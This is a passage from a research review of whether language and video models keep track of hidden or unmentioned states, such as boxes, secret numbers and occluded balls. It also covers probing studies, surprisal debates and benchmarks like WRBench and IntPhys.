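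That test counts "John not at home" as true because the sentence describes him as still on the way. If the story then moved on by an hour, a model that predicted the walk would continue could reasonably treat that answer as false. None of these studies varies both how much time passes and whether anyone is there to see what happens.

### Asking the model outright

It would be simpler to ask the model whether the candle has burnt down. Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues (2025) tested models this way in *PRAGWORLD*, with yes-or-no questions about conversations. They wrote 500 altered versions of 77 conversations by hand, using seven kinds of small change, such as replacing "didn't" with "did" or swapping oranges for watermelons. Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, answered 79% of the questions about the original conversations correctly and 74% of those about the altered ones. But it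 was right about a conversation and all its altered versions only 49% of the time, which tied for the best result among the ten models in the main comparison. GPT-3.5 scored 43%.

One small Llama model correctly answered 99% of the questions whose answer was "no" and 17% of those whose answer was "yes", so it evidently said "no" to almost everything. If every question in a candle test had the same correct answer, such a model would appear to understand candles either perfectly or not at all.

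Asking a model a question also tests whether it can handle the question. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared two ways of testing six models. To test grammar directly, for example, a researcher can give a model "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is". The alternative is to quote the phrase and ask which word is likely to come next. Direct measurement generally gave results as good or better, and the results of the two methods differed more when the question was less like simple prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) makes a similar argument about small models, which have more trouble with the question itself.

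Ivanova and colleagues also found, with their pianos and other items, that probabilities gave better scores than questions in nearly all cases. Some models gave every item the same rating. In the Mary study, models asked to judge coherence distinguished the stories with 52% to 77% accuracy, which was lower than the accuracy from perplexity for five of the six models. This comparison favours perplexity, because the researchers calculated it at the sentence they knew contained the contradiction, while a model rating the whole story has to find the contradiction. Probes also worked less well at the end of the story than at that sentence, so some of the information may have become harder to use by the time the model gave its rating.

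Asking about a change can also make a model look better than it is. "Has the candle burnt down?" draws attention to the burning, whereas the user who asked when to salt the lentils gave no such hint. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) found evidence of this in GPT-4. GPT-4 received the full state of a text game, usually with its rules, and had to predict the next state. Some changes followed directly from the player's action, such as a tap turning on. Others followed from the way the game's world worked, such as a cup in the sink then filling with water. GPT-4 predicted at most 77% of the first kind correctly and at most 50% of the second. When it had to predict both kinds at once, it sometimes left out changes of the second kind that it had predicted correctly when asked about those alone.

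Newer models would probably do better at these games, but the result shows why answering a direct question correctly is different from assigning low surprisal to the right ending. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers may also reach a conclusion that its immediate predictions do not reflect. For the most capable commercial models, asking direct questions may be the only option. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI withdrew access to arbitrary token probabilities for one version of GPT-3.5 two days before a conference accepted their paper.

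### The dispute over surprisal

Surprisal came into this work from the study of human reading, where its standing is now in question. Surprisal theory, which John Hale and Roger Levy developed in the 2000s, holds that a word is harder to process the higher its surprisal. Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, objects that the theory rules nothing out unless it specifies whose probabilities count. His proof is short. Take any set of difficulties d(w) for the words that could come next, and define a language model by

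P(w | context) = e^(−d(w)) / Z

where Z is the sum of e^(−d) over all those words, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Using natural logarithms, the model's surprisal is d(w) + log Z, which is the difficulty plus a constant for that context. Under mild conditions, then, some language model fits any pattern of reading times whatever.

Cotterell thinks researchers had avoided this problem by assuming that the right model was the one that best predicted ordinary text. Experiments have undermined that assumption. As models get larger, they keep getting better at predicting text, but their predictions of people's reading times improve at first and then get worse past a certain size.

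The objection is much weaker for the candle test, where the language model is the subject. The model's probabilities are fixed before anyone looks at the results, and they could easily fail to show the pattern for unseen change. Cotterell's argument would apply if someone tried many models, picked the one whose surprisals best matched infants' looking times, and presented the match as an explanation of what infants do.

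A second criticism, more directly relevant to tests of models, is that two models can arrive at similar probabilities in different ways. In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) examined three small models using 3,085 sentences that people had completed with a word of their own. The final probabilities of two of the models, GPT-2 and Pythia, were very similar (a correlation of 0.92), but the predictions developed quite differently inside the networks. In GPT-2, the probabilities of the words people had chosen changed sharply just before the output, while in Pythia they rose gradually from layer to layer. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026), a review, adds that estimates from intermediate layers sometimes match human responses better than those from the final layer, so it is not settled where in a network to measure surprisal.

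The number also depends on factors such as word frequency, ambiguity, set phrases and plausibility, according to *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025). One video model's prediction error followed movement on the screen rather than surprise. Wording is a particular problem for the candle test, because a model that predicts a burnt-down candle must divide the probability among "burnt down", "a stub", "a pool of wax" and many other phrases. Comparing the same ending across versions removes this effect only if the probability is divided the same way in each, and a longer absence might shift it from "a stub" towards "a pool of wax". Researchers can reduce the problem by adding the probabilities of several phrases with the same meaning.

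Passing all these controls would show that a model's predictions about text change as they should if candles keep burning in empty rooms. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues' comparison suggests that two models could pass for different reasons. Researchers would need an intervention like the one on the beaker to establish whether either model used a representation of the candle's state.

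## Do language models keep track of things the text has stopped mentioning?

Researchers have mostly used probes and interventions to study objects whose state a text describes and then stops mentioning, such as the contents of a box. Their results are therefore more relevant to whether a model retains that state than to whether it infers changes the text doesn't describe.

### Beakers and chests

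The beaker experiment that Andreas cited comes from *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021), which studied BART and T5, two models that are small and old by today's standards. Some of the texts listed beakers of coloured liquid and then gave instructions to drain, pour or mix them. Others were transcripts of a text adventure game. If a chest contains only a key and the player picks up the key, the chest is now empty, although the text never mentions this. The researchers trained a linear probe to recover facts of this kind from the activations at the words that named each object.

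With T5, the probe got every fact right for 76% of the beakers and 97% of the objects in the adventures. Someone who assumed that nothing had changed since the start would have scored 63% and 74%, so the probe's advantage was only 13 and 23 percentage points. It recovered the whole scene without a mistake in only 14% of the beaker texts and 54% of the adventures. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) reports that Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster found in 2023 that most of the probe's accuracy came from trivial cases.

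The intervention provides stronger evidence. The researchers took two texts with the same opening, one ending with the first beaker being emptied and the other with the second. They then copied the activations for the second beaker from the run in which it was emptied into the other run. If those activations encoded the beaker's state, the edited model should have behaved as if both beakers were empty, which neither text had described. T5's next instruction fitted that situation 75% of the time, compared with 38% and 29% for the two unedited texts. BART's did so 58% of the time, compared with 20% and 16%. About one in six of T5's instructions and one in three of BART's still did not fit a world in which the second beaker was empty, so the results are less clean than Andreas's later summary, in which the models never poured from the emptied beaker.

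BART and T5 also have an advantage over the models behind today's chatbots, because part of each network processes the whole text at once. The activations at the words "the first beaker" can therefore reflect a much later sentence. Chatbot models process text from left to right, and the activations at a word never depend on later words, so any updated record of the beaker has to be at a later point in the text.

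### Seven boxes

*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) describes a stricter test designed by Kim and Schuster. The text lists the contents of seven boxes, then describes one to 12 operations that change them, and the model has to identify what the boxes now contain. Researchers separately score the boxes that no operation has changed, because a model can get those right by copying the opening sentence. In early tests, models trained mainly on ordinary text did badly, even with 175 billion weights, and success seemed to depend on training with large amounts of computer code.

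Drożdż and Heilbron suspected the format was partly to blame, since a list of numbered boxes reads more like a program than a story. They wrote short narratives in which people carry up to four objects between up to four places, and compared the probabilities a model gave to the right and wrong locations of one object at the end. People had 40 seconds to read each story and chose the right location 79% of the time. They did worse when there was more to keep track of, but how recently the story had mentioned the object made no reliable difference. Pythia, a family of open models, reached human-level accuracy at 410 million weights. Two much larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, made almost no errors, regardless of the number of objects. Models also did well when the objects had invented names, so they were not just guessing where such things usually belong.

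Models can correctly answer questions about where an object is after the story has moved on to other things. A model might do this by keeping a running state of the whole scene and updating it as it processes the text, or by reconstructing the relevant part from the earlier text when it reaches a question.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tried to tell these apart using the boxes. The operation PUT adds a new object, REMOVE takes one away, and MOVE transfers one between boxes. In one example, the last four boxes keep a television, a brain, a book and a pin throughout, while three operations change the contents of the first three boxes as follows.

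| Text so far | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening description | apple | peach | clock, jar |
| Put the watch into Box 1 | apple | peach, watch | clock, jar |
| Remove the jar from Box 2 | apple | peach, watch | clock |
| Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1 | empty | apple, peach, watch | clock |

The text then stops at "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to name the apple, the peach and the watch. A model that keeps a running state should by then represent the contents of all seven boxes, whichever one the question concerns, while a model that reconstructs the contents on demand should represent those of Box 1 and little about the others.

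The researchers trained two kinds of probe on the activations at the final "the". For each of 100 possible objects, a global probe predicted which box the object was in, if any, and a local probe predicted only whether it was in the box named in the question. In CodeLlama-13B, a Meta model trained heavily on code, the global probes stayed below 0.3 accuracy on objects that the text had mentioned, where guessing would give about 0.12. The local probes reached nearly 0.9, where guessing would give 0.5. Other probes could identify which objects the text had mentioned, so the activations carried some information about the rest of the scene, but little about which box each object was in.

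The 0.9 figure can mislead, because most objects are not in any given box and a probe can score well by usually answering "absent". The local probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of their "present" answers were correct. That is a rough record of Box 1, though much better than anything the researchers found at positions before the question. At the box number within each operation, where a running record of that box might be stored, the probes found 29% of the objects present, and only 13% of their "present" answers were correct.

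The model seems to collect the relevant pieces of text in parallel, rather than applying the operations one by one across its layers. Each layer uses the output of the one before, so if the model had applied the first operation in an early layer and later ones further up, probes should have found the box's earlier contents in earlier layers, but they did not. For PUT, the researchers traced the parallel process to attention heads, which bring information from earlier words to the current one. Some heads locate where the text assigned something to the box in question, and others fetch the object named there.

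CodeLlama-13B is poor at the task. In the format used for the probes, it listed a box's contents correctly in at most 29% of cases, even with empty boxes excluded. Its probe results might therefore reflect a poor running state in a model that tracks poorly, but this is less likely because Llama-3.1-70B does better at the task and its probes showed the same pattern. Neither model is close to the best of 2026, however, and a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form. The evidence favours reconstruction in these two models, but nobody has established that the same is true of models that solve the task almost perfectly.

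### Removed from one box, missing from all

REMOVE works less sensibly than PUT. To answer correctly, the model has to avoid naming something that appears in the text. Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama marks the removed object with a "remove tag", a pattern in the activations at the object's name that later makes the model less likely to produce that name. When they erased the tag at the word "jar", the model listed the jar again. Probes could also decode which box had lost the jar from the activations at the box number, but erasing that information changed nothing, so the model did not use it.

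The tag therefore suppresses the jar everywhere, not just in Box 2. This never causes an error in the original task, because each object appears in only one box. The researchers predicted that it would cause errors in three situations that the task leaves out, and wrote 300 items for each. The last two columns show how often each model wrongly left out the object.

| What the text says | What is true | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
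|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. | Box 3 still has the hat | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. | Box 3 still has a pill | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. | Box 0 has the peach | 62% | 1% |

The hat is the least convincing case, because an instruction to take a hat out of a box that has no hat in it looks like a mistake, and a reader might reasonably suppose that the writer meant Box 3. The pill case is a plain failure of persistence, because when something happens to one pill, the model loses track of another that nobody has touched. Erasing the tag brought back the missing pill in 73% of CodeLlama's failures, so the tag is probably the main cause. Erasing it brought back the returned peach in only 24%, since the model also has to work out that the PUT came after the REMOVE.

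An ordinary accuracy score on the boxes task would not have revealed this. The mechanism gives right answers for a reason that has little to do with how boxes work, much as a model could pass the candle test by associating "hours" with "burnt down". The larger model made fewer of these mistakes, and almost none with the peach, so a more capable model might rely on a better mechanism. Tang and colleagues also saw signs of a weaker mechanism tied to particular boxes, but the tag overrides it.

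### Models trained to rearrange objects

Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, can learn to compute a state at every step. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained small GPT-2 and Pythia models on permutations, which are rearrangements of a fixed set of objects. Each model read a sequence of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects and had to give the order of the objects after each one. Five objects are enough to make the task hard, in the sense that many other tracking problems, including simulating simple machines, can be converted into it.

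The obvious method is to apply the rearrangements one by one. The researchers found no sign of that. Many of the models instead learned a procedure that depends on a property of rearrangements, which is that grouping them differently does not change the result:

a₁a₂a₃a₄ = (a₁a₂)(a₃a₄)

One layer combines neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, the next combines pairs into fours, and the next fours into eights. After l layers, the activations at each position summarise the last 2ˡ rearrangements, so seven layers are enough for a sequence of 100. Other models first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders, and then identified the correct order among the rest in a similar way. These models were generally less accurate than the first kind on sequences longer than those they had trained on. The order of the training examples alone could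 determine which procedure a model learned.

This result is compatible with the boxes result because the training required different things. A model that must give the order after every rearrangement has to compute it every time. In ordinary text, most objects never come up again, so a model can usually leave an object's state uncomputed until it is needed. Tang and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that the sentences about boxes name the objects they affect, so the model can find its answer by looking back for a name, whereas a rearrangement specifies only that whatever is in one position moves to another. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether models use either procedure for situations described in natural language, but their experiment shows that transformers can keep a current state.

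### A number that nobody wrote down

In all these tests, the text contains the information needed to work out the answer. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model can maintain a state that the text never gives. Huang, Sun and colleagues told the model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 and keep it to itself, then added a scripted reply in the model's name saying it had done so. They then asked whether the number was 1, 2, 3 and so on, each in a separate copy of the conversation, with 200 trials for each number.

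Suppose the model really has picked a number x before the question arrives, and answers honestly. Let P(x) be the probability that it picked x. It will say yes to the question "Is it i?" only when x equals i, so

P(yes | i) = Σₓ P(x) · [x = i] = P(i)

where [x = i] is 1 if the two numbers are the same and 0 if they differ. Adding up over all ten questions gives

Σᵢ P(yes | i) = Σᵢ P(i) = 1

The sum must be 1 even if the model picks some options more often than others, as long as its choice does not depend on the question.

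The 17 models scored between 0 and about 1.2, and 11 of them scored 0.05 or less. Those 11 answered no to nearly every guess. One version of GPT-4o scored 0 and another 1.085. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, scored 0.64. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models were estimating how likely each guess was to be right, and a guess at one number out of ten has only a 10% chance.

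A sum near 1 is only weak evidence of a hidden choice, though a sum far from 1 counts against one. A program that always answers yes to 7 and no to everything else scores exactly 1, and the version of GPT-4o whose sum was near 1 came close to doing this. It answered yes to 7 about 60% of the time, to 6 in 20% of trials and to 8 in 12.5%. If it had stored a number, its sum should have stayed near 1 whatever the range, but the sum rose to 2.18 for numbers up to 3 and fell to 0.08 for numbers up to 20.

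The same researchers also played a version of Twenty Questions in which the model was supposed to have chosen an object. Each question asked how it compared with another object, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant, and the game ended when no object on a list of 60 could fit all the answers. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o got through all 250 questions in 13.5% of games. Huang and colleagues attribute the contradictions to the lack of a stored choice, but one of their controls weakens that reading. When they told GPT-4o at every step what its object was, it still finished only 21% of games, and adding the correct rankings of size, weight and so on raised this only to 27.5%. Most of the failures must have some other cause, such as mistakes in comparing objects, so the number game is better evidence that the model lacks a stored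 choice.

### Replies, and newer models

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tried to track a model's secret choice through a game. After each turn, they copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which of ten candidates it had selected. In the number version of the game, GPT-4o's answer changed in 43% of turns, and for every model, the answer changed at least once in nearly every game. They concluded that the models' internal goals drift.

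Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that the model had no hidden choice that could drift. A model's activations depend only on its weights and the text so far. If a user says "choose secretly and reply DONE" and the model replies "DONE", the model is in exactly the same state in every conversation that begins this way, so there cannot be a hidden 3 in one and a hidden 8 in another. The model may favour some number when asked, but the question also influences the answer, and chance may decide between the candidates at that point.

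Shkolnikov tested this on two recent open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. When the models were told to choose secretly, their later answers were spread over the ten options. When the context stated the secret choice, the models gave it about 99.9% of the probability, and the drift that Luo and colleagues had reported almost disappeared. Once a model's own choice appeared in the text, the model also stuck to it in about 99% of cases.

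*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar point about games. Suppose the board reads "_ _ Z Z" and the player guesses J. If the word is "jazz", the host has to fill in the J, and if it is "fuzz", the host has to refuse. A host that has only the public conversation gets the same input in both cases, so it must respond the same way and cannot be right in both. The proof assumes that either word was possible. A model that always played "jazz" could work out its word again on every turn, so it would be perfectly consistent and would seem to have a memory without having one, like the program that always says yes to 7.

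Real models are not this reliable. Baldelli and colleagues had four open models host Hangman for a few turns, then made copies of the conversation. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its word, and in others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate. The models confirmed the word they had revealed, and no other, in 2% to 12% of games. This rose to between 82% and 98% when the researchers kept the models' private reasoning in the context from turn to turn. A short private note that the model rewrote each turn worked about as well. Four existing memory systems did not help, because they store only what the participants have said, which leaves out what the model has decided. The researchers also recorded failures at Hangman in late-2025 versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They note that chat interfaces normally discard the reasoning between turns.

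Another version of the test used a realistic task, in which a model plays a patient for a medical student to diagnose. Without private notes, the models were consistent in at most 26% of sessions, so the student might be questioning a patient who has no fixed illness.

For the question of persistence, these results show only that models can fail to keep track of a number that was never written down, although the results are sometimes taken to show that language models have no working memory. Nothing ever settled which number the model was thinking of. When an experimenter hides a toy, however, the toy has a location, and a text can record it before turning to other things. A model that cannot keep an unwritten number may still be able to keep track of a pot that the text has placed on a stove.

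### Running state or reconstruction on demand

If a model works out the state of a box only when asked, the box may seem not to exist for the model in the meantime. On this view, the model has a text and a way of answering questions about it, but no continuing world. The remove tag supports this view, because a model that kept track of seven separate boxes should not lose a pill from one when someone empties another. The hidden numbers also support it, because the model's output states that it has a number, but the model produces one only when the conversation calls for it.

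Hume's example of the porter offers a good reply. When the letter arrived, Hume reasoned that the stairs must have gone on existing while he sat with his back to them. He had not been keeping track of the stairs and only worked out that they must have been there when it became relevant, but nobody would say that he therefore lacked a conception of a lasting world. People also keep track of only part of what they read, and the readers in Drożdż and Heilbron's experiment lost track of objects that the larger models could still place. By this standard, the test is whether a model reconstructs things correctly in enough cases, including awkward ones such as the two pills.

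There is also some evidence that models form states before they need them. Drożdż and Heilbron cite research on models trained on moves in the board game Othello, which develop internal representations of the board and can use them even in positions that could not arise in a real game. But they also cite a model trained on routes through a city, whose internal map was incoherent although its predictions were nearly perfect. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026), which argues that much of a model's reasoning takes place in its activations, adds two findings from language. Probes can recover a correct description of a situation from a model whose answer about it is biased, and a reasoning model's activations can indicate whether its answer will be right before it has written out the relevant steps. Neither finding requires a complete running state, but both are hard to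 explain if a model computes nothing about a situation until it needs the result.

The difference between updating while reading and reconstructing on demand matters most when a question does not point to what has changed. The prompt "Box 1 contains the" identifies exactly what to look up, but "When do I add the salt?" does not mention water. A model that updated the kitchen as it read would have registered that the pot was dry on reaching the words "for an hour". A model that reconstructs on demand has to connect that hour to the question about salt. If it doesn't, it may give an answer that would be correct only if the pot still had water in it. Probes could help distinguish these cases by testing for the state of the water just before the question begins. The box task cannot distinguish them, because the contents of a box change only when the text says so. A model that assumed the same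 about a kitchen would answer every box question correctly but miss that the pot had boiled dry.

Writing out its reasoning can help a model keep track of changes, because it lets the model record the current state in the text. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, described three people standing in a line and swapping places up to ten times, then asked models whether one person was to the left or right of another. After ten swaps, Llama3-70B was right 52% of the time when it answered immediately, no better than guessing, and 84% of the time when it wrote out its steps. GPT-3.5 did no better when it wrote out its steps, and GPT-4o scored 100% without doing so. Writing might help because, as Tang and colleagues' results suggest, some of the signals that record a change fade as more operations follow. A model that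 writes down the contents of a box after each step needs to look back only as far as its last entry.

In Huang and colleagues' hardest test, a model had to think of four numbers, apply a long series of shuffles and deletions to them, and end up with two that matched. Models that answered at once succeeded in at most 26% of attempts, while DeepSeek-R1 always succeeded and o3-mini did so 97% of the time. The earlier replies were scripted, so these models can only have chosen their numbers when they began to write at the end, and they then reconstructed the earlier steps as if they had been holding four numbers all along.

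A written record can also outlast the reply that produced it if the software keeps it in the context, whereas activations computed for a single answer may not last. Baldelli and colleagues' rewritten notes depend on this persistence. But the text doesn't change until the model writes again. The note "burner on high, water just covering the lentils" will be the same after the user has been on the phone for an hour, though the water may have boiled away by then.

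## Do image and video models keep hidden objects in place and let hidden events continue?

Researchers can give video models the infant tests in nearly their original form. They can hide a ball, or turn the camera away from a burning match, and examine what the model generates for what happens out of view. If the match comes back into view at its old length, it has persisted but has not gone on burning. These tests can therefore separate persistence from unseen change, which the experiments with boxes could not.

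The results do not automatically carry over to text models. Writers often skip an hour and then describe what has changed, but continuous video shots that leave a process and return to it later are probably much rarer. A video model might therefore freeze a hidden match because it has seen few such examples, whereas a text model has read many. The systems here most like a chatbot are multimodal language models, which take in pictures or video as well as text and answer in words.

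### A ball in a hidden strip

In V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, an encoder turns each small patch of a video into a list of numbers that describes it, and a predictor works out the descriptions of patches it has not received. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) used this division to find out what the predictor puts in place of a hidden object.

They rendered pairs of short films in which a ball rolls along a row. The two films are identical up to a certain frame. The ball then rolls on in one and vanishes in the other, and the films differ only in the strip where the ball was rolling. The researchers hid that strip from the model from then on, let the predictor fill it in, and compared the result with the encoder's description of the strip in each film:

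e = (distance to "ball gone" − distance to "ball present") / distance between the two

If e is positive, the prediction is closer to the film that still has the ball. The researchers calculated e for 60 scenes at steps of 0.27 seconds and reported the share of scenes in which e was positive.

For ViT-H, the middle of the model's three sizes, this share fell from 0.92 at the first step after the ball disappeared to 0.00 at the second. For the largest size, it fell from 0.98 to 0.17. Results were better when the ball had already stopped. From about half a second on, ViT-H favoured the ball's presence in 41% of these scenes on average, compared with at most 7% when there had never been a ball. But copying the last visible view would have scored 97% or 98%.

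The encoder's output contained information about the hidden ball that the predictor failed to use. When a box closed over the ball and moved away, a probe could tell from the encoder's representation of the box whether the ball was inside, with 91% to 100% accuracy, for the next three and a half seconds. The encoder processes the whole clip at once, so it can draw on the earlier frames that show the ball. In a matching test in which the box opened again, the probe trained on the encoder's output detected the ball in only 2% of the predictor's outputs after half a second, and in none after longer delays. A probe trained on the predictor's output could still distinguish these scenes from scenes without a hidden ball almost perfectly, so some trace of the ball remained, but it was too weak to make the prediction resemble a scene with a ball in it.

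One possible reason is that the predictor fills a gap using whatever surrounds it at the same moment. When the researchers showed the ball again at the end of the clip, the prediction changed only at the step next to the ball's return. When they also hid 90% of the rest of the picture, as in the model's original training, ViT-H kept the ball for 1.1 seconds, but the other two versions still lost it quickly. Xie and Alanwar do not consider the cause established.

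With further training, a model could come to predict that hidden objects persist but do not change while hidden, or something close to the reverse. The researchers added a third film, in which the ball stops where it was last visible. They then recorded which of the three films the smallest version's prediction most resembled after 0.8 seconds.

| Further training | Ball has rolled on | Ball has stopped | Ball is gone |
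|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| Videos of people and robots handling objects, first run | 45% | 37% | 18% |
| The same videos, second run | 27% | 57% | 17% |
| Internet-style videos | 72% | 17% | 12% |
| Mixed training in which some patches disappear partway through a clip | 10% | 82% | 8% |

The model in the last row treats a rolling ball as if it had stopped when it went out of sight. The model trained on internet-style videos usually lets the ball keep rolling, but it kept a stationary ball in place in only 15% of scenes after about a second. In this one family of models, tested on simple rendered scenes, the ability to keep a hidden ball at rest does not guarantee the ability to continue a hidden ball's motion, or the reverse.

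### Surprise, movement and IntPhys scores

Researchers usually test a video model by measuring its prediction error, the counterpart of surprisal in text. Xie and Alanwar first applied this measure to films of magic tricks, many with a coin or ball that disappears from a closed hand. In one collection, viewers had rated 99 moments as surprising. V-JEPA 2's error rose and fell with the amount of movement on the screen and did not distinguish the moments that surprised people.

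A fast-moving hand is hard to predict whether or not anything impossible happens, so movement can hide the effect of a missing coin. The model may also have made no prediction about the coin. With real hands, even the encoder kept little information about it, and a probe could tell whether a closed hand held a coin only 56% to 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Prediction error alone cannot show whether the model made no prediction or the measure failed to detect one, which is why the researchers built the test with the two films. The human ratings are also an imperfect standard, since only three of the 99 moments came within a second of a hand visibly reopening.

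IntPhys, a benchmark from 2019, avoids part of this problem by pairing possible and impossible videos. A model gets a pair right if its error is higher for the impossible video. ViT-H scored 84.2%. After 3,000 training steps on rendered scenes of balls entering boxes, it scored 93.3%. It also predicted a ball inside a closed box in every test scene, up from at most 17% before the training. Learning about boxes might explain the higher score.

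Control experiments ruled that out. Training on similar scenes, but without the exercises in which the model had to fill in an opened box, raised the IntPhys score to 94.3%, although the model still usually lost a ball in a closed box. Training on scenes in which nothing moved gave 93.8%, but that model favoured keeping a rolling ball in only 18% of scenes after about a second. A model trained on objects that jumped to random places in every frame did so in 58% of scenes, yet scored only 88.7% on IntPhys. About half of the improvement over the original score seems to have come from adapting to the rendered scenes. Training on real hands taught the model to distinguish a hand holding a coin from an empty one, but its IntPhys score fell to about 30%, well below chance.

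The ranking of the training methods also depended on the rule for combining errors, and the researchers could not reproduce published scores under one common rule. Their result therefore applies only to the models they trained. It still clearly shows that a violation-of-expectation score can rise for reasons unrelated to the expectation being tested.

### Processes that stop out of sight

*Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) came closer to the candle test. Each of its 225 tasks gives a video generator a starting picture and instructions to start a process, such as water pouring into a glass or air leaving a mattress. Partway through, a piece of cardboard blocks the view, the lights go out, or the camera turns away. An AI system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then judges whether the process has moved on by the time the object is visible again. Its judgments agreed with those of human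 judges about as well as the human judges agreed with one another.

In videos generated by Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro, a process already under way continued in 84.6% of clips that showed it throughout and 17.4% of clips that hid it. These figures exclude clips in which the model failed to hide the object as instructed or never started the process. The models could show a mattress deflating, for example, but it stopped deflating when the lights went out. This matches the second row of the candle table, in which a candle burns only while someone is there. When the change also had to be physically plausible and the scene had to stay coherent, none of nine models succeeded in more than 9% of tasks.

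Models that let the user steer the camera did worst, showing the process advance in 0% to 3.4% of clips. When they did let the process continue, they tended not to turn the camera as instructed. Ma and colleagues suspect the cause is the training data, since developers often teach camera movement with computer-generated tours of static scenes. VMem, a model that stores earlier views, reproduced the first frame accurately and put the object back exactly as it had been. Storing earlier views can therefore help a model keep hidden objects in place but make it less likely to show changes that happened out of view.

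### When the camera turns away and comes back

In a generated video, a cat on a bedroom floor is about to jump onto the bed when the camera turns away. If the cat is still on the floor when the camera returns, the world seems to have stopped while out of view. A model may also fail by never turning the camera, or by moving the cat along with it, and a single score would mix up these failures. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces WRBench, a benchmark designed to separate them, using 9,600 videos from 23 models.

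For models that accept a camera path, software reconstructs the path from the finished video and compares it with the one requested. For models that take only a written prompt, it checks the general direction of the camera's movement. Other checks test whether the picture stays intact and whether the event looks right while it is in view. A separate AI model then judges whether the object left the view and came back in recognisable form. The benchmark scores the object's position and state against the expected outcome of the event only if the object passes this check. If the object never left the view, the clip counts as neither a success nor a failure, because it provides no evidence about hidden events.

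Only 2,073 of the 9,600 videos reached that last step. Some of the models with the best-looking videos rarely reached it because they kept the object on screen. Gen3C, which stores a three-dimensional record of the scene, brought the object back in 73% of its videos, but the returned object's state scored only 0.64 out of 1 on average. Lu and colleagues conclude that models tend to resume an object in the state it was in when the camera left it. Their scores measure agreement with the expected outcome, so they do not show how often an object was frozen rather than wrong in some other way, such as duplicated. The clips with and without an interruption are more direct evidence of freezing.

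Changes that left an object in the same place, such as folding or tipping over, were the hardest. They lowered the score for the object's state when it reappeared by 0.068 on average, while a change of position raised it by 0.038. The researchers suggest that a move gives the model a new location to track against the background, and that models need to remember what has changed as well as where things are.

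Larger models did not do better on this measure. The version of Alibaba's Wan 2.1 with 14 billion weights brought the object back in 18.2% of videos, compared with 13.8% for the version with 1.3 billion, but its score for the object's state was lower, at 0.621 compared with 0.657. Two Wan 2.2 models showed the same pattern, with a smaller drop in the state score. These differences are small, and the larger model may have been scored on harder scenes in which the smaller one never brought the object back. The results are good evidence that size alone did not solve the problem in this family of models, but they only weakly suggest that it made the problem worse.

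*World Observer* (2026) objects that such benchmarks rely on an AI model to judge whether a returning object looks natural, which cannot verify where the object went while out of view. The objection is strongest for scenes with several moving objects, where many positions look plausible, and matters less for a cat that should be on the bed or a match that should be shorter. In Lu and colleagues' comparison with human judges, the automatic scores for the returned object's state reversed the human preference in eight of 136 video pairs.

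Some developers have tried to build unseen change into their models. *LiveWorld* (2026) describes a video model in which one process advances the world, including the parts out of view, and another draws what the camera sees. On WRBench, the model brought objects back in 39.6% of videos, more than any other model of its type, but it scored only 0.600 for the state of those objects, so it evidently still gets some hidden events wrong.

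### Training on hidden objects

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, turned the infant experiments into training material. They wrote 150 programs that generate animated scenes in which balls roll through tunnels, screens pass in front of rows of objects, and cups with something under them change places. Each program produced 10,000 clips with different colours, lighting and speeds. They trained an existing Nvidia video model on the 1.5 million clips, giving it the first half of each and having it generate the second.

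Twenty people then compared videos from the trained model, PWM-WROP, with those of 13 other models, without knowing which model had made each video. PWM-WROP came third, with a rating of 1,680 on the Elo scale used in chess, compared with 1,724 for the two leaders. Among the models that, like PWM-WROP, had to continue a clip from its last frame, the next best was rated 1,457. In one scene, a cup hides a ball, and a turntable carries the cup from the front to the back. PWM-WROP's video showed the correct cup being lifted, while the video from a commercial model, Seedance 2.5, showed the ball under whichever cup was now at the front.

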